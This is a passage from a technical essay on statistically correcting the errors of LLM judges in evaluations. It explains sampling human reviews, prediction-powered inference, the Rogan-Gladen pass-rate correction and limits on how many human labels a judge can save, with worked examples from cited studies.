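Reviewers also read a random 80 of the 800 answers on which the judges agreed, and find that the judges were wrong on eight. At that rate, the judges were wrong on about 80 of the 800, though with so small a sample the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 150. The 200 reviews of disputed cases don't catch any of these errors. If the developer corrects the eight that reviewers found, about 72 remain.

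The effect on the pass rate depends on the direction of the errors. If the judges wrongly passed four of the eight answers and wrongly failed the other four, the errors cancel out and 70% is about right. If they wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed one, they passed six too many in the sample, which scales up to 60 too many among the 800 and makes the true pass rate about 64%. Shared errors often run in one direction because judges tend to share biases, such as favoring answers with headings.

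In their study of hostile users, Zeng and colleagues ran a word list and OpenAI's moderation software over 1.5 million messages, and at least one of the two flagged about 5%. A check of 29 messages that neither had flagged found four that at least one should have caught. If that small sample is typical, the two detectors together missed more than twice as many messages as they flagged. Many of the flags were also wrong. After allowing for false alarms, the researchers lowered their narrower estimate of mistreatment aimed at the chatbot from 3.0% of messages to 0.90%. They did not adjust that figure for missed cases.

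Leaving doubtful cases out of the results can also introduce bias, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for judges that abstain when their confidence is low. If a judge abstains more often on one system's weak answers than on another's, the first system's score will rise even though its answers are no better.

### Adding the average difference

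The most direct correction uses a random sample from all the answers. The developer takes the judge's average score over everything and adds the average gap between people and the judge on the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (H_i - J_i)$$

$J_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $H_i$ is the human score, $N$ is the number of answers and $n$ is the number in the sample that people score. If a judge's average helpfulness score is 3.9 over 10,000 answers, and people score a random 100 of them 0.4 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected score is 3.5. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It also works for pass rates, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it doesn't require a list of the judge's biases.

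A developer who reviews all the disputed answers but only a tenth of the agreed ones does not have a simple random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an estimator that allows for this. When the judge's score itself serves as the prediction of the human score, it becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(J_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(H_i - J_i)\right)$$

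where $r_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the answer had of being reviewed. For a disputed answer in the example, $\pi$ is 1 and the human verdict simply replaces the judge's. For an agreed answer, $\pi$ is 0.1, so each correction counts ten times. With seven wrong passes and one wrong fail, this gives

$$\frac{600 + 100 - 10 \times 6}{1000} = 0.64$$

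with an uncertainty of about five points either way. If people review only disputes, $\pi$ is zero for every agreed answer, and no calculation can recover the errors there.

With a poor judge, the basic correction can be less precise than the human sample alone. A refined version adds a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

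With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate equals the basic correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it leaves out the judge's scores. Software sets $\lambda$ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

### Correcting a pass rate from two error rates

Another method, which applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, comes from medical screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate is

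$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

because it passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The developer estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from answers that people have labelled.

In their blind reviews, Barres and colleagues found that DeepSeek had passed 29.5% of the checks that a reviewer failed, and failed 3.3% of those that a reviewer passed. So $q_0$ is 0.705, $q_1$ is 0.967 and the denominator is 0.672. With these error rates, the correction would change a judge's pass rate as follows:

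| Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 45% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 97% |

The judge wrongly passes nearly a third of bad work and wrongly fails 3.3% of good work. At a pass rate of 90%, these errors cancel out because there is much more good work than bad. Weaker systems produce more bad work that the judge can pass by mistake, so it inflates their scores most and understates the gap between weak and strong systems.

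In these figures, a single blind reviewer's verdict counts as correct. Reviewers also make mistakes, so some of the judge's apparent errors will be the reviewer's.

The correction also works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all the work being corrected, and in CoworkerBench they probably aren't. On 104 answers to checks about keeping confidences, the judge was harsher than the reviewers, failing 13 that they passed and passing six that they failed. By the judge's verdicts, the three strongest agent configurations pass 68.6% of these checks. Correcting with the general error rates would lower that to about 58%, while adding the average difference between the reviewers and the judge on the 104 answers would raise it to about 75%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the general correction would move this score in the wrong direction.

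Barres and colleagues chose not to correct their scores, and they explain why for the scores on whole runs. After discussion, the reviewers failed eight of the 73 runs that the judge had passed (11%) and passed none that it had failed. But the reviewed runs came from only two models, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks. The benchmark's main measure is also the share of tasks that an agent passes three times out of three, and the best agent scores 50.0%. If 11% of passes were false and the errors were independent, only about 35% of tasks would be true triple passes. If the judge made the same mistake on all three runs of a task, the figure would be about 44%. They could not tell which figure was closer, so they warn instead that the reported pass rates may be too high.

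*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers. A model judged whether the items in each pair were similar. On a labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Because the model wrongly calls about 3% of dissimilar pairs similar, the correction matters most when similar pairs are rare. It lowers an apparent rate of 5% to about 2%, and the researchers set apparent rates below 3.2% to zero. They acknowledge that the method assumes constant error rates across all the pairs.

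Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The pass-rate correction, using one set of error rates for both systems, put Gemma 33.0 points behind, and it was still behind across the whole uncertainty range.

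The problem was the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates. With separate error rates for each system, the range was −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The weighted average-difference method, also with separate labels for each system, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large.

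Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each system, saying whether the systems share one set of human labels, and making a weaker claim when the denominator is small or differs between systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favours the average-difference method over the pass-rate correction, because it makes better use of the same labels. The pass-rate correction mainly suits a developer who tests many systems and cannot afford new human labels for each. Even then, the developer needs some labels from every system to check that the error rates are stable.

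### How many human reviews are needed

Kim starts from the number of human ratings, $n^*$, that would give the desired precision without a judge. If a judge rates $N$ answers and people rate a random $n$ of them, the precision is the same when

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - R^2}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.7 and the developer would need $n^* = 200$ human ratings without the judge. If the judge rates 2,000 answers, $n = 65$ human ratings are enough. Having the judge rate more answers hardly helps, because $n$ can never fall below $n^*(1 - R^2)$, which is 60 here.

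An $R^2$ of 0.7 is optimistic for open-ended dimensions. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people rated a random 5% of a chatbot's answers (198 answers, with three ratings each). A model judge's scores had a rank correlation with the average human rating of 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for helpfulness. Squaring these gives a rough $R^2$ of 0.31 and 0.18. The developer in the same example would then need about 142 human ratings for technicality and 167 for helpfulness, so using the judge would save only a sixth of the human ratings for helpfulness.

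The developer has to estimate $R^2$ from a pilot study, and an overestimate leads to collecting too few human ratings. If the developer plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 ratings will give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of the planned 200.

Reviewing more of the answers that the judge predicts badly slightly reduces the number of human ratings needed. Kim takes two groups of 500 answers, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest plan needs 94 ratings, 33 from the well-predicted group and 61 from the other. By the same formula, an equal split would need about 101. A bad split wastes far more ratings. If 150 come from the well-predicted group and 45 from the other, the developer pays for 195 ratings and gains nothing from the extra ones.

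Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. For pass-or-fail scores, the best possible unbiased correction reduces the human labels needed by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the share of answers that the tested system gets right. A judge that is no better at judging than the system is at the task can therefore at most halve the number of human labels, however many answers it grades.

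For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdict is correct on 900. If the judge fails 50 good answers and passes 50 bad ones, $\rho^2$ is about 0.2, and 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 125 would without the judge. In the best case, the judge fails all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would. The judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, so its agreement rate alone doesn't show how many human labels it will save.

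In the experiments, the saving stayed below a factor of two for all six systems on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B or, slightly, when the judge gave probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. It assumes random sampling and that judging is as hard as the task itself, though checking whether an answer suits a tired reader may well be easier than writing one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four.

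The proof's main condition often fails in pairwise comparisons between similar systems, because each system wins about half the time and the judge is right more often than that. Even then, the savings can be small. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, $\rho$ is twice its agreement rate minus one, so the judge must agree with people more than 85% of the time to save more than half of the human verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between closely matched systems in the 2023 data. At that rate, a developer who would otherwise need 200 human verdicts still needs 168.
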